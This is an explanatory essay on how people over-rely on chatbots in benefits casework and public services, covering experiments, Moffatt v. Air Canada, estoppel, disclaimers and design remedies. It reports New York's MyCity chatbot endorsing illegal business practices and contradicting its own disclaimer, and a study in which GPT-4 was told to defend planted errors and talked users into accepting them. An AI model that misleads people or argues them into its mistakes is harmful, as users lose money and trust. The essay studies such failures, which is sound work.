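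The figure for easy questions is also uncertain because it rests on only four questions. The break-even point would be 72% if unaided accuracy on easy questions were really 70%, and 90% if it were 80%. The figure is probably too high, because the researchers classed questions as easy when the control group did well on them, and some of those results will have been luck. The same problem makes the figure for hard questions too low.

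Three questions that appeared in every version of the test provide a rough check. Caseworkers got 58% of these right unaided, 82% after a right suggestion and 25% after a wrong one, so the break-even point is about 59%, close to the figure for medium questions. None of these figures reflect how harmful a mistake is.

Nava's real chatbot answered 85% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% to 82% on the sets of 45 that caseworkers answered. When the researchers made 89 of the questions open-ended, which is closer to what caseworkers would type, it got 76% right, and it often made mistakes because it focused on irrelevant details. These scores are well above the break-even points for medium and hard questions but close to the break-even point for easy ones.

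However, the chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than it is on average. The researchers used plausible wrong suggestions for only four easy questions, compared with 20 hard ones, which suggests that the models also made fewer mistakes on questions that staff found easy. An organization could check this by having staff answer a sample of real questions unaided, then scoring the chatbot separately on the ones they found easy.

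### The real chatbot in use

Nava also tried its chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was inside software the caseworkers could use to look up benefits for their clients. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports the results. Nava published this evaluation of its own product, although researchers from Cornell and Georgetown took part, including several who ran the experiment.

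About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. Forty percent of users were willing to recommend the chatbot. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who would not, was 11, so about 29% would not. There were signs that the chatbot eased the strain of caseworkers' jobs, but too few people answered the final survey to be sure.

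The report's headline result, that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%, seems to come from the experiment with simulated suggestions rather than the pilot. The figure is relative, and Nava's *New year, new challenges* (2026) gives it as a "42% relative increase". In the experiment, average accuracy across all the chatbots rose from 49% to 70%, or 21 percentage points. An agency that read "40%" as 40 percentage points would expect almost twice that gain.

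The real chatbot gave quotations from its sources with each answer, and the language model couldn't alter them, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost*. The experiment lacked this safeguard. But the real chatbot's figures on use and satisfaction don't show how often caseworkers compared an answer with its quotations, or what they found.

Chen and colleagues also list preventing hallucinations as one of the chatbot's features, but it scored 76% on open-ended questions, so staff still need to check its answers.

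Interviews during the pilot suggest that some caseworkers were careful. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some preferred to check each program's official website, and others worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer had last been updated. Some used the chatbot to double-check steps and documents before advising a client. These caseworkers started with an answer of their own, so they could compare it with the chatbot's.

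Others didn't open the chatbot when they felt they already knew the answer. This matters for the break-even calculation because the experiment showed caseworkers a suggestion for every question, whether they wanted one or not. If staff mostly ask about things they don't know, wrong answers to easy questions will do less harm than the experiment suggests. That harm could return if an organization built suggestions into every screen, or if staff got into the habit of asking the chatbot about everything.

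### Other officials using AI advice

Staff may like a tool that doesn't improve their work. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The tool used small open models to draft follow-up questions for workers and their former employers, and the officials could edit the drafts. The officials worked on 200 past claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool.

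All eight officials rated the tool useful. But reviewers who didn't know which questionnaires had been written with AI showed no clear preference for those questionnaires, and the tool saved an average of 4 seconds, which was not statistically significant. Two officials who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questionnaires with it. This suggests the tool may help some staff catch up with their colleagues, although the evidence comes from only two people.

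The trial tested drafting, so it can't show whether officials would notice a false statement about the rules. It does show that comparisons with past work can mislead. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the agency's original questionnaires by 54% to 31%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also preferred what officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Without that control group, readers might have attributed the apparent improvement to the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

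Officials disregard some automated advice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real discussions among child welfare workers who had a computer-generated risk score for each case. The workers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. The tool was a scoring system rather than a chatbot, and an extreme score stands out in a way that a chatbot's wrong answer doesn't.

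The most encouraging result comes from a task where staff had the evidence available. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles that a court had decided without a response from the person being sued. Of 188 such cases, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have ruled for the creditor at all. The researchers worked with court attorneys and judges to design an assistant that checks a case against a list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation.

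For requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, the assistant reduced users' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%, compared with working unaided. These figures don't measure how often users caught the assistant's own mistakes. But a reviewer who doubted a recommendation could check the cited page, while the caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations would make caseworkers more accurate too.

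## Who bears the loss when someone acts on a wrong official answer?

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistake if neither the user nor the staff catch it. A small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to do so in 2024, although that ruling doesn't bind any court. When the chatbot belongs to a US government agency, the user usually bears the loss, just as they would if an employee had given the same wrong advice. British law protects people a little better, but mostly when a public body made them a clear promise.

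Researchers count following any wrong answer as overreliance, but a judge asks whether following it was reasonable, given who gave the answer and how easily the person could have checked it. A passenger who relies on an airline chatbot's wrong answer about a refund can therefore win in court, even though researchers would call that overreliance.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket.

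The chatbot's answer was wrong. Its words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on Air Canada's policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt also telephoned an Air Canada representative, who said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the representative said whether passengers could claim it after travelling. Moffatt had access to a chatbot, a written rule and a member of staff on the same day, but still came away with the wrong answer.

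Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and emailed the airline for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the case, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

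Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's actual argument was, if anything, stranger, because it would also have excused the airline from liability for its human employees' mistakes. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information is on an ordinary page or comes from a chatbot.

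The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He therefore found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot.

This rule makes sense for ordinary customers, who cannot know which part of a website is out of date. It is less obviously sensible when the answer links to the correct page, and another adjudicator could decide that someone spending $1,600 should have followed the link.

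Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Without two $10 addition errors in the decision, the damages would have been $670.88.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is much more famous than its legal weight justifies. It is a tribunal's decision, not a court's, as the American Bar Association's Business Law Today points out. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and its decisions don't bind courts or even its own members in later cases. Rivers decided *Moffatt* on written submissions alone.

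Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but didn't provide a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers found that it hadn't proved a defense based on the contract. A company that submitted a clear term excluding liability for its chatbot might do better, at least where consumer law allows such terms.

The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the case that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have repeated a wrong answer that an employee had written. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers's reasoning applies equally to a language model, because it depends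 on whose website the answer appears on, not on how the software produced it.

Some legislators have reached the same conclusion. In Utah, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement.

Even where the law favors customers, most may still bear the loss. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and still waited 15 months for $812. If the same wrong answer cost 100 passengers $650 each and five of them won refunds, the airline would repay $3,250 and keep $61,750 that it should not have collected. Small claims therefore give a company only a weak financial reason to fix its chatbot, though bad publicity may give it a stronger one.

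### Why US agencies can usually go back on wrong advice

Estoppel is a legal rule that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on. It often works between private parties but almost never against the US government.

The leading case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a federal disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. Before working extra hours as a school bus driver, he asked the Navy's personnel staff how much he could earn. The staff described a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an official document that was also outdated. He followed their advice and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

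The Court ruled against Richmond. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only money that Congress has authorized, and Congress had not authorized a pension for someone who earned as much as he did. If an employee's mistake could entitle Richmond to the money, staff could in effect change the law by misstating it. The justices didn't rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but they noted that they had reversed every lower-court finding of it they had reviewed.

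One reasonable argument for this rule is that agencies answer millions of questions and might stop giving advice if every mistake were binding. But the rule puts the loss on the person least able to spot the mistake. Richmond had asked a human specialist about his own situation and received a printed document. Most chatbot users get less than that, so they would be unlikely to do better.

New York's highest court took a similar view in *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988). The city had mistakenly given a developer a permit for a tower 12 stories too tall. The court held that the city could still enforce its zoning rules, and that the developer could have discovered the mistake with reasonable diligence. The developer later had to remove the extra floors. Unlike Rivers, who thought an airline's customer needn't double-check its website, the court expected the developer to check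 the permit.

The law makes some exceptions. The IRS, the federal tax agency, must cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. Congress created that protection in the 1980s, and it is unclear whether a chatbot conversation would qualify. The Supreme Court has also overturned criminal convictions of people who acted after officials told them their conduct was legal. Those rulings may help someone facing prosecution, but not someone who has lost a benefit.

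### When a promise binds a British public body

In the UK, someone who relied on a public body's statement may be able to use the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In the best-known case, a health authority promised Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled people that they could live in a particular home for as long as they chose, then decided to close it. In 1999, the Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because no public interest was strong enough to justify breaking it.

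A chatbot's answer would have trouble meeting the same standard. British judges require the statement to be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. They also expect taxpayers who want to rely on the tax authority's advice to have disclosed all the relevant facts. LITRG found that GOV.UK Chat wrongly answered a one-line question about giving a house to a sister, and someone who typed that question would hardly have disclosed all the relevant facts. A public body also usually cannot bind itself to do something it has no legal power to do.

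The remedy is different too. Moffatt got money, but a court that upholds a claim of legitimate expectation will usually order the public body to keep its promise or reconsider its decision. The person also normally has to apply for judicial review within three months. This route suits someone who is about to lose their home better than someone who finds out a year later that they owe tax.

A UK taxpayer who makes an error in a tax return because the government's chatbot gave a wrong answer may be able to avoid a penalty. Penalties for these errors depend partly on whether the taxpayer took reasonable care, and consulting the chatbot is some evidence of care. The tax itself would probably still be due.

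### Answers that are binding in practice but not in law

US agencies were giving automated advice long before they used large language models. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) surveyed these tools across the federal government and interviewed the officials responsible for them. One tool, the immigration service's chatbot Emma, had responded to more than 35 million inquiries from over 11 million users.

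Blank and Osofsky argue that for most people, the government's explanation of the law is "practically binding". Few can afford a lawyer to check it. Calling the agency may not help either, since one news report they cite put a taxpayer's chance of getting through to the IRS at one in nine.

Yet the tools they studied sometimes presented unsettled law as clear, or left out exceptions and requirements. In *Simplexity* (2025), Blank and Osofsky give that name to the government's practice of explaining a complicated law simply without simplifying the law itself or showing users how complicated it is. A chatbot built on a language model can do the same even when it invents nothing.

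The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work, commissioned *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). The study reports that agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on automated guidance, but it warns that users may rely on it more than agencies intend. Because people often enter facts about themselves, they may assume that the answer takes all of those facts into account even when it does not.

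In *Exceptional Cases*, Cauble (2025) discusses an example from Blank and Osofsky's book. A recent graduate uses the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that asks a series of questions, to check whether the cost of an MBA is tax-deductible. Suppose the tool wrongly indicates that it is. If the graduate deducts $20,000 and pays tax at 22%, they will underpay by $4,400. The IRS can add a penalty of 20% of that amount, or $880, if it finds the graduate was negligent.

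What the graduate eventually pays depends on how far the law lets them rely on the tool. The table ignores interest.

| Legal effect of the tool's answer | Tax owed | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,400 | $880 | $5,280 |
| Defense against penalties | $4,400 | $0 | $4,400 |
| Binds the agency | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Blank and Osofsky propose that an agency should be bound by a tool's general statements, those that don't depend on what the user enters. If an answer depends on the user's details, as the graduate's does, the user could cite reasonable reliance on it only as a defense against penalties. This compromise makes sense because the user may have entered something incorrectly. But it gives weaker protection for the tailored answers that people are most likely to trust, and the graduate would still owe $4,400.

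ACUS recommended only that agencies consider whether relying on a tool in good faith should be a defense against penalties, and that they tell users what they decide.

Someone who paid an accountant for a wrong answer may be safer from penalties than someone who got the same answer free from the IRS. Taxpayers can defend against penalties by showing that they relied on a qualified adviser, according to the law firm Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). Tax software offers less protection. In one case, the Tax Court held that a well-known program was only as good as the information entered into it. In another, it rejected the IRS's claim that software malfunctions can never excuse a mistake, but the taxpayer still owed the penalty.

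None of this helps people when a tool wrongly tells them they can't claim something. Blank and Osofsky found simplifications that worked against taxpayers as well as ones that favored them. A graduate who wrongly believes that a cost isn't deductible will pay too much tax and face no penalty, so they may never learn that they lost money. A passenger who doesn't claim a refund because the chatbot wrongly said the deadline had passed may never find out either.

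### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In a press release, the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in March 2024 and found that it told businesses they could do things that were illegal.

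*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that New York City's chatbot wrongly told journalists that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash. It also wrongly said that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances. When a lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, the chatbot firmly said no. The journalists then asked the same question twice and got two very different answers.

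The journalists reported what the chatbot said but not whether any business acted on it. If a restaurant owner had, the waiters would have lost money first, although they had never used the chatbot. The owner could then have had to repay the tips and pay a penalty. Neither the waiters nor the owner could probably have recovered the money from the city, because New York's courts are so reluctant to hold it to its mistakes.

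Shortly before the investigation appeared, the city's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned Air Canada's chatbot at a public panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that the city couldn't risk losing people's trust even once. His remark is also partly true of legal liability, because a government can often avoid paying for the kind of mistake that cost Air Canada $812.

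The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its disclaimer, warning users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot had stayed online for almost two years after journalists first reported its errors.

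### When the wrong answer came from ChatGPT

People have a much weaker case when they relied on a chatbot that doesn't represent the organization. In a 2026 case in New South Wales, Australia, Inland Fireworks missed a deadline after ChatGPT gave it a wrong address. ChatGPT isn't an official source for anyone's address, so the company couldn't argue that the body it was dealing with had misled it. If the address had come from that body's own chatbot, asking for more time would have been much easier to justify.

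Another Australian case shows that such users may get little sympathy. Branden Deysel followed ChatGPT's suggestion to bring a claim against a former employer, almost 900 days after the 21-day time limit had passed (Byrnes, 2025, *Use of AI criticised by FWC*). He didn't follow its advice to consult a lawyer or union representative. Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, said the case showed the "obvious danger" of relying on AI for legal advice, according to the law firm Swaab's *Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission*. The claim was so late that his use of ChatGPT made no real difference to the result.

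Tribunals can reasonably treat a company's own chatbot differently from a general-purpose one like ChatGPT. An airline, for example, can correct its own chatbot but not ChatGPT, and it benefits when customers use its chatbot instead of calling. But users may not see much difference, especially if both run on the same model and give the same answer.

### What a disclaimer does in court

A disclaimer can protect an organization even if it doesn't make users more careful. The organization can argue that it never accepted responsibility for the answer, or that nobody who had seen the disclaimer could reasonably have relied on it.

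Britain's House of Lords decided *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* in 1963. An advertising agency had asked a bank about a client's finances, and the bank gave a favorable reply "without responsibility". The client then failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The judges accepted that people can sometimes sue over careless advice, but held that the bank's disclaimer protected it.

British law has since limited such disclaimers. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. The House of Lords refused to let the surveyor rely on the disclaimer, partly because surveyors knew that buyers of such houses would probably depend on the valuation and not pay for another. The same argument could apply to an airline that encourages passengers to use its chatbot and knows that few check its answers.

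The second argument helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. *Walters* was a defamation case about a general-purpose chatbot, so it doesn't contradict *Moffatt*. Rivers's decision in *Moffatt* doesn't mention a disclaimer, so it's unclear how he would have treated one.

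A disclaimer should count for less when the organization contradicts it, as New York City did with MyCity. A user could fairly argue that the city had told them both to trust the chatbot's answers and not to trust them.

A US agency's disclaimer often only describes protection that the law already gives the agency. The notice could still be useful if it were specific. ACUS recommends that an agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers say so prominently, including in the written record of the conversation. It also recommends giving users that record, with the date and time.

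### What organizations have to disclose

Disclosure laws mostly require organizations to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies and other providers to design their chatbots so that users know this, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and must come no later than the user's first interaction.

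Under the Act's timetable, this duty took effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but for Article 50 the proposal gave extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Companies that break the disclosure rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

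US rules on disclosing AI vary by state. California prohibits companies from passing a bot off as human to sell people something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks, and some licensed professionals must disclose it from the start in high-risk situations.

Passengers using an airline's chatbot usually already know that it is a machine, as almost all the participants did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Passengers would benefit more from knowing whether the airline will honor the chatbot's answer, but neither Article 50 nor these state laws require the airline to tell them. ACUS's recommendations for US agencies come closer to calling for this disclosure, but agencies are free to ignore them.

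## What helps people rely on a chatbot only as far as it deserves?

An airline can make its refund chatbot's answers better, or it can help passengers tell which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues call these system-side and user-side responses. Helping passengers is harder, and the most promising ways to do it are to show the rule next to the answer and to tell them which kinds of question the chatbot gets wrong. The evidence for both is limited and comes from simulated or general-purpose systems rather than working official chatbots.

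### Why better answers don't finish the job

People have a reason to check an answer when they expect the check to save them more than their time is worth. Suppose a passenger would lose $400 by relying on a wrong deadline, and a ten-minute check finds the error half the time. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, a check saves $20 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × $400). If it is wrong one time in a hundred, a check saves $2 on average. A passenger who values ten minutes at $5 would therefore have reason to check the less accurate chatbot but not the more accurate one.

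Better answers still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose one airline chatbot makes 10 errors in every 100 answers and passengers follow 6 of them, while a better chatbot makes only 1 error and passengers always follow it. The better chatbot would mislead 1 passenger instead of 6. But that passenger would be very unlikely to catch the mistake, and the airline might take longer to hear about it because fewer people would be looking for errors.

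### Declining to answer, or asking a question first

A chatbot that declines a question avoids misleading the user but also gives no help, so whether declining is worthwhile depends on which questions it declines. Suppose a chatbot would get 90 of 100 questions right and declines 12. If it picks the 12 at random, it will still get about 10% of the rest wrong. If 6 of the 12 are questions it would have got wrong, its error rate falls to 4 in 88, or under 5%, but it also withholds 6 right answers.

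General-purpose models hardly ever decline to answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on questions about UK government services. When given no example answers to imitate, no model declined more than 1.4% of the time. Most of these rates were too low to distinguish from mistakes by the software that counted refusals. GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, left 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered in its pilot.

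Sometimes a chatbot needs only one more fact to answer correctly. The Open Data Institute, the British nonprofit behind these tests, describes a model that told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline. The model hadn't asked about the charity's legal form, which determines the correct return and deadline.

Asking users questions does have a drawback, however. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a simulated general-purpose assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and half got it immediately. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

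People who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). Perhaps they saw that the recommendation matched their preference and assumed it met the requirement too.

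This isn't a reason for official chatbots to stop asking questions, because a good question normally prevents some errors, and the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance. Suppose that asking "Did you cancel, or did the airline?" raises a chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 95%. If passengers accepted wrong answers at the rates in the experiment, about 8 in 100 would accept a wrong answer when the chatbot didn't ask the question, and about 3 in 100 when it did.

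### Handing the user to a member of staff

A handover to a human helps only if that person can do more than the chatbot. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes a pilot in New York's WIC program, which provides food and nutrition support to women and young children. The team added live chat to the program's virtual assistant, Wanda, so people with complicated questions could reach a human.

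Local agencies run the program, so the state's live-chat agents had no access to the systems that held applicants' cases and often had to refer people elsewhere. The state decided to improve the assistant and the website instead. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda had thought they were starting an application, and a handover wouldn't correct that belief unless somebody noticed it. This is one organization's account of its own project, and it doesn't include how many wrong answers the agents caught.

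Handing questions to staff takes up their time. If a chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day and passes on 12% of them, and each takes eight minutes to answer, staff will need 160 hours a day. An airline could limit handovers to decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as cancelling a ticket. The agent would also need to check the rule itself, since an agent who consults the same chatbot may repeat its mistake.

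### Putting the rule beside the answer

Quoting the rule word for word makes a chatbot's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task without help. Reading one quoted sentence beside the answer takes a passenger less effort than finding the rule without the chatbot, but opening a long page and searching it may not.

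A small pilot by Zheng and colleagues is consistent with this. Twenty-one people each saw one recommendation that broke a requirement listed on their screen and one that contradicted a source they had to open. Six spotted the broken requirement, but only one spotted the contradiction. The sample was very small, and the two kinds of error may have differed in other ways. The pilot also didn't compare showing a rule with linking to it, but the result is still a reason to show the rule itself.

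The quotation has to include the rule's conditions. If a passenger cancelled their own trip but the chatbot has found the rule for flights the airline cancelled, the words "if we cancel your flight" will show them that the rule doesn't apply. If the quotation starts at "you can claim a full refund", it will make the wrong answer more convincing. Quoting also works badly when the answer depends on several pages, because a condition may be on a page the chatbot didn't find.

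### Naming the questions the chatbot gets wrong

People can learn where a chatbot makes errors from a targeted description, such as "This chatbot often gets refunds for partly used tickets wrong," but not from a general disclaimer that errors happen.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) is the main test. It recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and some had the AI plus warnings about the types of items it often got wrong. Each person labeled 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one set of five harder items and 20% of another set of five. The warnings appeared on the harder items and gave the AI's accuracy for that type.

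On two of the three tasks, the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI with warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. But overall they weren't significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings. Blanchard and colleagues say the study showed improvement across all three domains, which is more than these results support.

The warning helped most clearly when people had to distinguish two similar kinds of woodpecker. They could tell the birds apart unaided, but did worse when the AI gave them a wrong label and no warning. With the warning, they went back to judging for themselves. Warnings didn't help in the same way with short reviews, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still couldn't tell which reviews were fake. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate and could spot the AI's errors without a warning.

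Cabrera and colleagues also think the warnings made people rely more on the AI for the ordinary items, where it was usually right. This is only a possibility, because the difference from people who saw no warnings was not significant for those items. If the effect is real, it would be useful, because a general disclaimer can make people doubt everything.

They recommend descriptions that are simple, limited to common or serious failures, and clear about what to do. An airline, for example, might add "Check the partly used tickets section before you cancel" to its warning. It would need to test its chatbot on real questions first, and update the warnings whenever the chatbot or the rules changed.

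Cabrera and colleagues defend warning people about a known weakness, rather than simply fixing it, because fixing one failure in an AI model can cause others and a warning can help in the meantime. A warning is reasonable when the chatbot is right fairly often on the topic. If it is right only 20% of the time, as on some of the birds, the chatbot would do better to decline and show the page.

Later evidence is sparse. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to see whether people checked riskier topics more carefully. We also do not know whether members of the public would remember a warning about partly used tickets, or recognize that it applied to them.

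### Making people answer first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they can accept the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

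In one design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines the results from all three designs for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
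| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 75% of the time, so participants were also rejecting a lot of good advice.

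The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two. People found them more complex than the ordinary AI. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better when the AI was wrong.

Later studies have had mixed results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed an experiment in which some people predicted a risk before seeing the AI's prediction. Answering first brought their overall reliance closer to the ideal level, but didn't necessarily help them tell when the AI was better than they were. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who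 Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

Answering before the chatbot does seems to suit staff better than the public. A caseworker who knows the rules can commit to an answer and then look into any disagreement. A passenger who doesn't know the deadline can only guess, and may be annoyed at having to. An airline could instead show the rule and ask the passenger which case applies before the chatbot answers, but that would need testing.

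### Signs of overreliance in ordinary use

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of overreliance in the behavior of 77 people using GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon and in the desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted believable errors in the model's answers and told it to defend them. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

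By comparing these records with how far the errors had affected people's work, the researchers found five patterns:

- **Pasting without editing.** In the trip task, people who relied too much pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful people pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Reading the task first.** Careful people often began by reading the instructions or the article before they turned to the model.
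- **Going back for every step.** In the ranking task, people who relied too much returned to the model for each item, while careful people read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Rough editing.** In the article task, people who relied too much scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text. Careful people changed particular words.
- **Doubting, then giving in.** Some people paused, questioned the model about its answer and then accepted it. One explained that they had discussed their disagreement with the model and "it convinced me".

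Users giving in after a discussion is the most relevant pattern for an official chatbot. A passenger who asks the chatbot "Are you sure it's seven days?" is trying to check the answer, but only with the source that may be wrong. Pasting matters less, because people can ask about a deadline without pasting anything.

None of these patterns proves overreliance. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so some may have pasted to save time. Others may not have cared much about the result. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. An organization could reasonably use these patterns to choose conversations for staff to review, but not to decide that a particular user is careless.

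An airline also has a record of what its customers did next, which most researchers lack. If it discovers that its chatbot gave the wrong deadline for two weeks, it can compare the claims of passengers who got that answer with those of passengers who got the right one. This would measure reliance on a real mistake, though it wouldn't show who had tried to check the answer. The airline would also need to protect passengers' privacy and put the mistake right for those it affected.

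### A small test

To find out where people misjudge a chatbot, an organization could plant known errors in a trial, but never in its live service. An airline might recruit 450 adults who agree to join a study in which some information could be inaccurate. They would make decisions about imaginary bookings, so nobody would lose a real refund, and they would earn a bonus for each correct decision. Before they left, the airline would point out every error and give them the correct information.

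A third of the participants would use the chatbot, a third would ask staff, and a third would have only the written rules. Everyone would get the same six questions. In the chatbot group, one of the six answers would be wrong, preferably a mistake the chatbot had really made. If 60% of the 150 people in that group followed the wrong answer, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

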